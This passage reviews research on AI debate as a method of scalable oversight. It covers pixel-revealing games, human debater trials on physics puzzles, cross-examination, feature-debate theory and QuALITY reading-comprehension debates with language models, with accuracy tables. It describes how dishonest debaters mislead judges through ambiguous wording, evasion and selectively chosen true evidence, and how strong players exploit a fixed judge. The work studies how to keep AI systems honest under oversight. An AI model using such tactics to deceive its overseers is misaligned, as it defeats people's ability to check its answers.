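They also changed who chooses the answer. The first player names whichever label it can defend best, and the second player tries to lower the judge's score for that label. They measured how often the first player's label was correct, since that is the answer a user would receive. In their version of consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer, choosing the label and four cells that the judge will score highest.

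The table gives results with a frozen judge for MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

| Accuracy | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, four random cells | 60.6% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| Judge, averaged over every choice of four cells | 93.5% | 79.4% | 49.1% |
| Consultancy, player's label | 90.4% | 72.6% | 40.9% |
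| Debate (four turns), player's label | 95.3% | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Similar network shown the whole image | 99.2% | 90.5% | 70.9% |

Debate beats consultancy on all three datasets, and by a lot on the harder two. On MNIST, its improvement over the judge given four random cells looks even more impressive than in 2018. The second row makes this less impressive, because it shows the result of averaging the same weak judge's opinions over every possible set of four cells, with no players. This average requires access to the whole image, which the players also have, but no strategy. Debate does about as well, slightly better on MNIST and slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

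The experimenters then varied the players' skill by having them choose at random among their best few moves instead of always taking the best one. Accuracy fell as the consultant got stronger, because a stronger consultant is better at finding the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. From the weakest to the strongest consultant, it fell by 3.1 points on MNIST and by 22.8 points on a version of MNIST without the simplest statistical differences between digits. The debaters' accuracy barely changed. This favours debate, since the worry about very capable systems is that they will exploit a fixed judge. But the opponent seems to help by keeping the first player away from those rare sets. There is little sign that the exchange of moves gives the judge access to harder questions, which is the benefit expected from the complexity argument.

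To separate the two effects, the experimenters trained judges during the game, using the true labels. Irving and colleagues had refused to do this, and their objection still holds if the game is meant as a rehearsal for real oversight. But the training is useful for diagnosis, because a trained judge is much harder to fool. When the judge was trained this way and could see the first player's label, consultancy reached 94.4% on MNIST and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, in a run with a smaller search, debate was about one point ahead (46.0% against 44.9%), a difference the experimenters estimate is not statistically significant.

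A rule from the original proposal, which allows both debaters to give the same answer, also caused a problem. When the second player had to name a label right after the first, it often named the same one. Neither player could then gain anything from the pixels, so they revealed uninformative ones. When the judge saw only the pixels, its accuracy fell to about 58%, roughly what it scored on random cells, even though the first player's label was right in about 94% of the two-turn games. The problem was avoided when the second player named its label only after all the cells were visible.

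The experimenters don't conclude that debate fails in general, and images are an unusual case. Random parts of a picture usually give evidence for the right label, so averaging over them works well, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The experimenters also suspect that arguments help most when the judge is less capable than the players, rather than just less informed. In their one attempt to add something like an argument, each player could attach a single bit, a 0 or a 1, to every cell it revealed. The players mostly used the bits to repeat the label the first player had already named, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed.

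## What was learned from people playing the debaters?

The two sides in the digit game did not argue in words, which is what debate is mainly for. Askell, who worked with Irving at OpenAI, told an audience in 2018 that the language models needed for that did not exist yet. The OpenAI researchers therefore had people play the debaters.

### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues built a website for a guessing game with three people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge sees a blank canvas. One debater is randomly assigned to lie, because both might tell the truth if they could choose. The debaters can say whatever they like and draw empty rectangles on the judge's canvas. Each debater can also reveal one pixel of the photograph per game.

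In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says the animal is a cat and Bob says it is a dog. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If Bob says the top is green, Alice can reveal a pixel there to show that it isn't. If he says it isn't green, he has to explain why the blade is green only in the middle, which gives Alice another claim to test. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no explanation left.

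The threat of revealing a single pixel can settle claims about many. Suppose Alice says that twenty particular pixels are black. If even one of them isn't, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can infer that all twenty are black. Irving and colleagues concluded that the real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

They found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew the game, and the honest player usually won. They gave no win rate and left formal experiments for later. Their blog post explains that they usually protected the liar by limiting how fast the judge could ask for information, because making up a detailed lie is hard mental work. Without this limit, a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and the honest player would read them off the picture while the liar struggled.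 An AI system might lie as fluently as it tells the truth, so a win of this kind is weak evidence about AI debaters.

A player outside the research team who described several games online became more optimistic about debate but doubted that single pixels proved much. Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but no single pixel can show that a whisker is there. Eye shape was about the only feature that one pixel could reliably settle, because the debaters would draw the pupil differently and so had to disagree about some point between the two outlines. The judge got most of the information from the rectangles, which showed where the eyes, nose and ears were supposed to be.

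Many disputes in these games were about what a pixel meant, not its colour. One player revealed a pixel that was indeed dark grey and said it was part of a pupil, but the opponent showed that the pixel next to it was almost black. Knowledge also mattered. The same player once won as the honest debater by pointing out a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs don't have. A judge who didn't know this would have had to trust the player, and a liar could invent a similar fact about coats that no pixel would refute.

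Another forum user suggested that the honest debater could read out the exact colour values of many pixels. The player agreed that this would beat the liar, but only because the game puts little limit on how much the debaters can say. In real use, the judge's time is scarce, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may not understand the raw data.

### A question for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed turning such games into a proper research programme, with studies designed by experimental psychologists and other social scientists. They saw no reason to wait for better models, because whether people are good enough judges is a question about human psychology. For each kind of task and judge, the experiments would test whether the winning strategy is honest.

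Testing whether honesty is the winning strategy is hard because, if honest debaters beat liars picked at random, the liars may just lack practice. Irving and Askell suggested training the debaters against each other and keeping the ones who win, but they acknowledged that a better lie might still exist. They worried most about false positives, experiments in which debate appears to work but would fail with stronger debaters.

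The researchers hoped to find or train "superjudges", like the superforecasters in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The superforecasters were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years. Brief training also improved ordinary forecasters for at least a year, which suggested that judging might be teachable too.

Choosing questions was harder. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and a full proof of the right answer has to be too long for the debate. Otherwise, the honest side could win without responding to its opponent. Experts know enough to debate such questions, but few have practice building a consistent false story.

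The OpenAI group tried a few expert debates informally. One was about whether two complexity classes, PP and BPP, are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, so never cleared up this simple misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

That debate was about how fast a quantum computer can decide whether any setting of a logical circuit's inputs makes its output true. Red, the liar, claimed a known algorithm solves this in about N² steps for N inputs. Blue said the problem almost certainly takes exponentially many steps. Each could cite one genuine sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false.

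Blue kept asking Red to specify one step of the algorithm. Red said that the step takes a small amount from one amplitude and adds it to another, where an amplitude is a number whose square gives the probability of an outcome. Blue objected that, according to the Wikipedia sentence, the probabilities must always add up to one. For example, the squares of the amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but moving 0.1 from the second to the first gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to 0.98. Red answered that a measurement after each step repairs the total, and Blue replied that the laws of physics also apply before the measurement.

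All the judges picked Blue, including several who only read the finished transcript. The debate had reduced a question that normally takes years of study to some arithmetic with squares, as debate is supposed to do. But this was one debate among colleagues, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* presents it as an illustration, not as data.

### Physics questions in 2019

The larger attempt was less encouraging. In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Ouyang and Irving at OpenAI ran debates between people to find rules that reliably favour honesty (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). They tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, as Michael and colleagues later did with science fiction stories, but settled on short puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, the solver must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube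 with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) Such puzzles need little mathematics, but they use concepts that confuse people who haven't studied them. The team avoided questions where even the debaters could only say what happens and not why, such as one about the odd behaviour of a slinky.

The debaters, some of them contractors, knew more physics than the judges. At first they exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after reading a debate with the judge-alone baseline and with their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. This last condition is close to the later consultancy baseline.

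The Turk workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. Barnes and colleagues then stopped making statistical comparisons and set a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. Team members held most of the later debates among themselves, looking for a way to cheat, changing the rules and trying again. The main results are therefore descriptions of what went wrong and how the team responded.

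The dishonest debater often avoided the weak part of an argument by pretending not to understand a question, complaining that it was vague or asking a different one back. The judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer, and both sides ended up repeating their best points. The team responded by limiting each round to one claim from the round before. The judge decides only the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

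A dishonest debater could break the problem down in a misleading way and then say only true things within that breakdown. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the whole debate attacking this argument than when they could present their own. The team made the debate symmetrical, so that both sides present an argument and attack the other's, writing at the same time.

These changes led to the following procedure.

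1. Each debater writes an argument of two to four claims. Together with the statement it supports, it can be at most 250 characters long.
2. Each debater then writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they receive.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objection is left or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

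Someone has to choose the objection in step 4, and the judge can't do it well. Two physicists may each say that the other has made a mistake, and a layperson can't tell whose accusation is worth pursuing. Barnes and colleagues at first let the dishonest debater choose, as a deliberately harsh test. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described a better rule, under which either debater can choose by giving up a small part of their score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, reach it, and regain the lost points by winning, while a dishonest debater facing a correct argument keeps losing points without ever finding a mistake.

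The judge also assumes that one debater is perfectly honest, and so looks for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two whole arguments. Barnes and colleagues argued that this assumption doesn't have to be true of every debate as long as it makes honesty the best strategy. They were less sure about its effect in training, where two dishonest models might get no reward for lying a little less.

### Cross-examination

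Short, narrow rounds also made it easier to exploit ambiguity. A debater with 250 characters has to use ambiguous phrases, and a liar can choose their meaning later. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a bubble in an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it does end up under water, but the water doesn't spill, because the air had been taking up that space before. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase at all. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack. The honest debater could point this out, but rarely in a way that a judge could follow in so few characters.

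Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. A colleague, Chelsea Voss, suggested questioning an earlier version of the opponent, which the team called cross-examination. A debater picks one of the opponent's past statements and asks a copy of the opponent, saved when the statement was written, what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose a meaning to suit whichever part of the argument is under attack.

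In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest side attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "ice and air", the honest side attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes almost none of the judge's time.

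Ambiguity is also a problem in the complexity theory behind debate. The halving trick for checking a long computation requires the debaters to describe the computer's memory exactly. If the memory is longer than the whole transcript, they can only describe it vaguely, which lets a liar hide the faulty step. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the liar about single bits of the memory and hold the liar to the answers. Barnes and colleagues report that this expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can take exponentially long to check.

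Cross-examination also seemed to help in several practical examples, though the team gave no figures. They still had no way to handle arguments so large or confusing that neither debater could find the flaw, and Barnes told Filan that changing the rules would not fix this.

### What people cannot stand in for

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team had to imitate cross-examination. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the two went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. This only works if both play in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. The team also designed a version in which a partner waits outside the room to play the saved copy, but had not tried it when they wrote up the work. Even the replay version assumes that each debater can predict what the other will say. Two copies of one model might manage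 this by sharing their internal computations, which two people can't do.

People are also poor substitutes for debaters that have trained against each other. Askell pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, played nearly five million games in training, while a single expert debate in which the players could take back moves lasted many hours. No human team can search for lies on that scale. A lie that works for a human debater would presumably work for a stronger AI system too, but if people fail to find one, that is weak evidence that none exists. The successful lies in the physics debates are therefore stronger evidence than the honest wins in the cat-or-dog game.

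People stood in for the AI debaters in these experiments, but the judges were human, as they would be in training. In training, though, the judges would face AI systems rewarded for finding whatever persuades them, rather than human debaters.

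## Why did debate need natural language to become testable?

By the end of 2019, OpenAI's researchers had tested a wordless version of debate between programs and had people debate in words in the programs' place, but they had not tested programs debating in words. Irving and colleagues gave a practical reason in their 2018 blog post: "today's natural language modeling is insufficient for this task." Their paper adds that open-ended dialogue systems were still far from human performance and that researchers had trouble even evaluating them. This gap mattered a lot because most of their claims about debate concern how a judge responds to statements.

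### What a pixel cannot do

The central claim of debate is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Testing this requires one debater to say something false, the other to try to expose it, and the judge to decide whom to believe. The digit game couldn't test the claim because neither player could say anything false after the opening labels.

The cat-or-dog game came closer to testing debate because its players argued in words. After Bob claimed that the cat's eye was a blade of grass, he had to keep inventing explanations to defend the claim. Lying should be hard in debate because a liar has to support each lie with another, which a player who only reveals pixels never has to do.

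Words also let a debater exploit the judge's existing beliefs. Irving and colleagues worried that a falsehood might survive a good rebuttal if the judge already believes it, because the rebuttal may rest on premises that only the debaters accept. Testing this requires claims that people have opinions about, and the network that judged the digits had no opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), each human judge first records whether a claim is true or false, with a confidence from 0 to 100. Two debaters running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then argue for and against the claim for three rounds, and the judge answers again. Researchers can compare the two answers to see whether the debate corrected people who started out wrong.

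Judges may also have to deal with words they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that an object called the "free functor" stands in a certain relation to a second object, that there is only one such second object, and that only one thing can stand in that relation to it. If Alice then denies that there is only one free functor, the judge can rule against her without knowing what a functor is. It is unclear whether people do this reliably, or whether a debater can mislead them with a statement that looks logical but isn't.

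The questions that debate is meant to answer are also expressed in words. Examples in the 2018 paper include finding the best article about cats and writing a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing works. Even its question of whether an image of the sky supports the theory of cosmic inflation needs words, because most judges would learn nothing from the patches of sky a debater revealed until somebody explained what the theory predicts.

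### What wordless games can test

Some of the 2018 claims don't depend on language. AlphaZero's success at Go gave Irving and colleagues some confidence that self-play could produce debaters far stronger than people, and the digit game let them measure the effects of precommitment and move order. They asked for more games like it that would imitate some property of human judges without the complications of language. They also thought researchers could study biased judges and moral questions with human debaters, without waiting for better dialogue systems.

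*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate.

1. The world is a list of features, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. In the digit game, the features are the pixels. Both debaters know all of them.
2. The question asks for the value of some function f of the features, which is also between 0 and 1. In a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.
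3. The debaters name their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
4. They take turns revealing features, N each. A random draw decides who starts.
5. The judge knows in advance how probable every possible world is, and works out f̂, the average value of f over the worlds that fit the revealed features.
6. The first debater scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and the second scores the negative of that. Whoever's answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

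The judge makes no mistakes in this calculation, but does ignore the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

Suppose the question is whether ten lamps are all on, and the judge starts out thinking each is as likely to be on as off. All ten are on. Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0, with five moves each. Alice reveals five lamps that are on, while Bob spends his moves on irrelevant features, such as the colour of the walls. The judge still doesn't know about five lamps, so the estimated probability that all ten are on is 1/32, or about 3%. Alice scores 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94 and loses, although her answer is right and Bob has revealed only true facts. With nine moves each, she could bring the judge to 50%. With ten, she could show every lamp and win. In the five-move game, the best answer for either player is 3%.

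The example is unfair to Alice because her side needs ten facts. If one lamp had been off, Bob could have proved his answer in a single move.

In general, truthful answers win when the question depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. Kovařík and Carey prove that one more relevant feature can make the result as wrong as possible. In their example, features can take any value between 0 and 1, and the question is whether N + 1 of them all equal exactly 1. As long as one of these is hidden, the judge's estimate stays at zero, even if the answer is yes.

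Two other kinds of question cause trouble. One is whether an odd number of lamps is on. If each lamp is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until the last lamp is revealed. If lamps are usually off but these are on, the judge keeps expecting the remaining lamps to be off, and swings between a confident yes and a confident no as each one is revealed. The other kind lets a debater stall. Bob reveals an unlikely fact that seems to settle the question in his favour, and Alice must use a move to reveal another unlikely fact that cancels it. Kovařík and Carey describe versions in which Alice needs several moves to cancel one of Bob's facts.

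Debate does better when each argument is independent evidence. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Three arguments for "yes" multiply the odds by 8, 2 and 2, and one argument for "no" divides them by 4, so the final odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. If each debater makes their strongest argument first, the judge's probability of "yes" is 67% after one move each, 80% after two and 89% after three. A short debate is then roughly right, and the judge can stop as soon as the debater who is behind can no longer catch up.

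Kovařík and Carey also conclude that if swapping who speaks first changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate probably doesn't track the truth well.

The model leaves out false statements. Kovařík and Carey reason that a debater gains nothing by lying if an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check and punish it. But the central claim is about whether opponents and judges can do this, and the model can't test that claim because it assumes they can. The model does show that true facts alone can mislead a judge who calculates without error but ignores that the debaters picked the facts.

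Kovařík and Carey consider it critical for debaters to make high-level claims, such as "the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear". In the lamp example, Alice could replace ten moves with the single claim "all ten lamps are on", provided that Bob could challenge it by naming one that is off. The judge could then settle the question by checking that one lamp.

### Sentences in place of pixels

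Irving and colleagues had suggested a game with a hidden Wikipedia page, from which each player could reveal one word. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, did something similar with whole sentences. They used two collections of reading-comprehension exams for Chinese students of English. RACE has formal written passages with four possible answers per question, and DREAM has dialogues with three. Teachers wrote the wrong answers to be plausible.

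The researchers assigned each possible answer an "evidence agent", which had to quote the sentence from the passage that would most increase a judge's confidence in that answer. The judges included simple word-matching programs and BERT, a neural language model. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge and kept the best. Others were versions of BERT that learned to predict how the judge would react, and their training didn't require anyone to know the right answers.

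Perez and colleagues then showed people a question, the possible answers and one sentence quoted from the passage, without the rest of the text. On RACE, sentences chosen by one of the learning agents led people to pick the agent's answer 74.6% of the time when that answer was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong. The rates were similar for sentences chosen by human annotators, at 75.1% and 30.4%.

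These figures overstate how much quoting favored honesty. Without seeing any sentence, people already picked the right answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong one 15.8% of the time, partly because the wording of some exam questions gives the answer away. Quoting a real sentence therefore helped right and wrong answers alike, adding about 22 points to a right answer's share and 15 to a wrong one's, which almost doubled the wrong answer's share.

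In the version closest to a debate, each agent contributed a sentence and people read all the sentences together. In one RACE passage about fire, single sentences had persuaded readers that big fires start by themselves, from cigarettes or from dry grass. Readers who saw all four sentences correctly chose human carelessness. The table gives people's accuracy on 100 questions from each collection.

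| What people read | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences from competing agents (best type of agent) | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

With the agents' help, people got most of the benefit of reading the whole passage by reading about a fifth of it. But most of the gain came from reading any relevant sentences, and competition between the agents added only about four points over a simple similarity measure. The best type of agent also differed between the two collections. The BERT-based agent that did best on DREAM scored 69.9% on RACE, about the same as the similarity measure.

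The competing agents also helped machine judges. A BERT judge trained on short RACE passages scored 44.1% on long ones when it read the whole text, and up to 50.2% when it read only the sentences the agents selected.

Agents that could test every sentence on the judge model sometimes found ones that persuaded it for no reason a person would accept. In a passage about a Chinese tower, the sentences chosen to support two wrong names each persuaded the judge, though they gave no evidence for those names. On RACE, people were more convinced by sentences from agents that had to predict the judge's reaction than by those from agents that could test it, perhaps because such quirks are hard to predict. This matters for the digit game because both players could test every move on the judge.

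Perez and colleagues introduced sentence meaning and readers' beliefs, which the digit game lacked. Quoted sentences, like pixels, still really were in the source, and no agent could argue that another's quotation was irrelevant.

### Arguing in words about a hidden image

Later models could both quote and argue. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, returned to debates about images, with debaters that argued in words. The debaters were four open vision-language models, which process both images and text: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo. The judge was a larger language model that couldn't process images.

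As in the 2018 experiment with digits, the debaters saw an image and the judge didn't. The 2018 judge received actual pixels from the image, but this judge received only what the debaters wrote. Each debater described the image in detail and then argued for two rounds. The judge rated each claim for relevance, plausibility and detail, and checked whether it was consistent with the same debater's description. Debaters could lose points for contradicting themselves, but the judge could not compare either description with the image.

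In Adhikari and Lapata's study, each model answered the question first, and two models debated only if their answers differed, so no model was assigned a wrong answer. The questions came from three test sets: yes-or-no questions about pictures, college-level problems from several subjects, and math problems with images. In the consultancy condition, one model defended its own answer while the judge asked questions. The table gives the accuracy on the questions that each model answered differently from at least one other model.

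| Model | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

A judge that couldn't see the image picked better answers than the models that saw it. Accuracy rose by a large margin for the weakest model and by 5.5 points for the strongest, for which debate was hardly better than consultancy. Accuracy could fall when one debater was much weaker than the other, as in some matches between Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL.

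The models won debates about as often as they were right. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge considerably more often than it was right. This supports the idea that an opponent makes it harder to convince a judge of a wrong answer, even when all the evidence is secondhand.

Adhikari and Lapata also trained two models on the judge's written reasons, without correct labels from people, and tested them on a dataset left out of training. LLaVA-OneVision's average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.5%, and an older, weaker model's rose from 45.3% to 52.1%.

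Because each debater defended its own answer, the experiment mostly tested whether debate exposes mistakes. A model trying to deceive the judge might do better than one that has misread a picture. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model that makes up details can still mislead the judge.

### What words added and what they took away

With language, a debater can say something false, defend it and face an objection to it. The judge can also be a language model, which makes experiments far cheaper. The judge in the image debates gave reasons for its verdicts in more than 8,600 debates, while in OpenAI's physics debates a motivated person might spend an hour on one. Researchers can also give the same transcripts to human judges to check whether the model is a good substitute.

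In natural-language debate, experimenters could no longer compute the best moves. In the later image game with 36 cells, they could check every possible choice of cells. Even with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words. Nobody can search them all for the most persuasive lie, so if the honest debater wins, the liar may have missed a better lie. Kovařík and Carey add that a stronger debater may win from a position that favours the weaker one. The result of a language debate therefore depends partly on which models argued and how well.

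Language also removed the guarantee that the evidence is genuine. The 2018 proposal required that guarantee, and the image debates of 2025 did not have it. Debates about texts hidden from the judge can restore part of it by letting the debaters show the judge passages from the text.

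## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the text?

In the standard test of text debate, both debaters can read a long story that the judge cannot see. The stories usually come from QuALITY, a collection of English texts with four-option multiple-choice questions. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, to read the texts in full and write the questions. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three quarters are fiction, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, which judges are unlikely to have read.

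To find the hard questions, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds each to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. They counted a question as hard if most of these people got it wrong but readers with unlimited time got it right. About half of the 6,737 questions qualified. When three new readers answered a sample of the hard questions, their majority answer was right 89.1% of the time. Readers also named the most tempting wrong answer to each question. Debate experiments set a tempting wrong answer against the right one, so a judge who guesses is right about half the time.

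In one story, an alien ship has captured a group of people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters who are pursuing them. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and added that bounty hunters typically ask for this. The quotation is genuine, but the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is missing from a story, so a judge who hasn't read it has to notice that this writer never quoted a passage mentioning bounty hunters.

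### Quotations a judge can trust

The debaters can say anything they like about the story, so the judge needs some evidence that isn't just their word. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations, which the judge saw highlighted in yellow. Later experiments with language models instead used a simple program to check quotations. It ignored punctuation and capitalization, looked for an exact match in the story, and marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

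A verified quotation is like a revealed pixel in the digit game, because it comes from the source and the debater chose it to support their case. But the debater can also tell the judge what the quotation means and lie about the rest of the story.

### Two null results

The first experiments on QuALITY found that arguments did not help judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had 14 professional writers produce 2,944 arguments, half for right answers and half for wrong ones. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three quoted snippets. The writers earned 10 cents whenever a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

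The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds with the full text. Some saw only the text, some also saw snippets from both sides, and some saw the text, the snippets and both sides' arguments. On the roughly half of questions with the most reliably tempting wrong answers, snippets raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments didn't raise it further (71.7%).

The writers had picked those snippets to persuade the judge, so the snippet condition was already a minimal debate, in which each side showed its best evidence without comment. The null result therefore concerns the effect of adding written arguments to the snippets. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers who replied said they distrusted the arguments and had ignored them, some from the start and some after being misled.

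Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), for which ten new writers each wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, now had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time with snippets alone and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments as well. Under a second bonus scheme, which made abstaining worthwhile unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

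Poorly written arguments don't seem to explain the result. The researchers reread a sample and rated both sides' arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, where 10 meant they couldn't think of a better one. Nearly nine in ten counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they attacked. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were a problem because both answers had some merit.

### The debating team

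Michael and colleagues changed most of this design in 2023. Their judge never saw the story and had as much time as needed. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each debate, the two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then alternated. The judge could question them between rounds and decided when to end the debate.

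A scoring rule rewarded judges for honest probabilities and for brevity. If p is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who continues twice scores about −0.25 if they end 90% sure of the right answer, and about −3.4 if they end 90% sure of the wrong one. Each debater's score depended on the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, with no penalty for length, so that a losing debater wouldn't give up early.

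The study had 413 sessions. Each was either a debate or a consultancy, in which a single consultant defended a randomly assigned answer. The debaters and consultants were either people or GPT-4, and the judges were all people.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
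| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debate also took less of the judge's time. Human debate was the only setting in which the average judge scored better than someone who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues think consultants need more quotations because nothing else supports their claims, whereas a debater's claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

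Dishonest human consultants convinced the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancy, the judge failed to extract decisive evidence that the consultant was hiding. In debate, the most common problem was that the honest debater overlooked a useful passage, which happened in 46% of the mistaken verdicts. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging, since better debaters should overlook less. But better debaters would also be better at lying, and we can't tell from the experiment which improvement matters more.

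With GPT-4, debate had no advantage. The model repeated itself (35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared) and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It also lied unconvincingly. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because catching it in a lie showed them that its answer was wrong.

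The comparison in the table is imperfect because the team collected debates from February to August 2023 but only added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed along the way. The researchers ran partial checks for these differences. They also note that the high accuracy they found might be partly because dishonest debaters missed a winning strategy or gave up too easily.

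### Language models that argue well enough

Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported the first clearly positive result with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used hard questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round the two debaters each wrote up to 150 words at the same time. Consultants could write 300 words per round, so the judge read about the same amount in both conditions.

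Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to improve the debaters without training them. The debater writes N versions of its next argument. A second model, which like the judge hasn't seen the story, estimates how likely each version is to convince a judge, and the debater uses the one rated most convincing. The strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo with N = 16.

In the human test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers had selected these people for agreeing with each other and explaining themselves well. They didn't select for accuracy, because a real supervisor of such a system wouldn't have the answers to check against.

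| Judge | Hears nobody | Consultancy | Debate | Has read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

The last figure for people comes from Pang and colleagues' readers. The true ceiling is probably higher, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions and shows that people could sometimes guess the answer from the wording alone.

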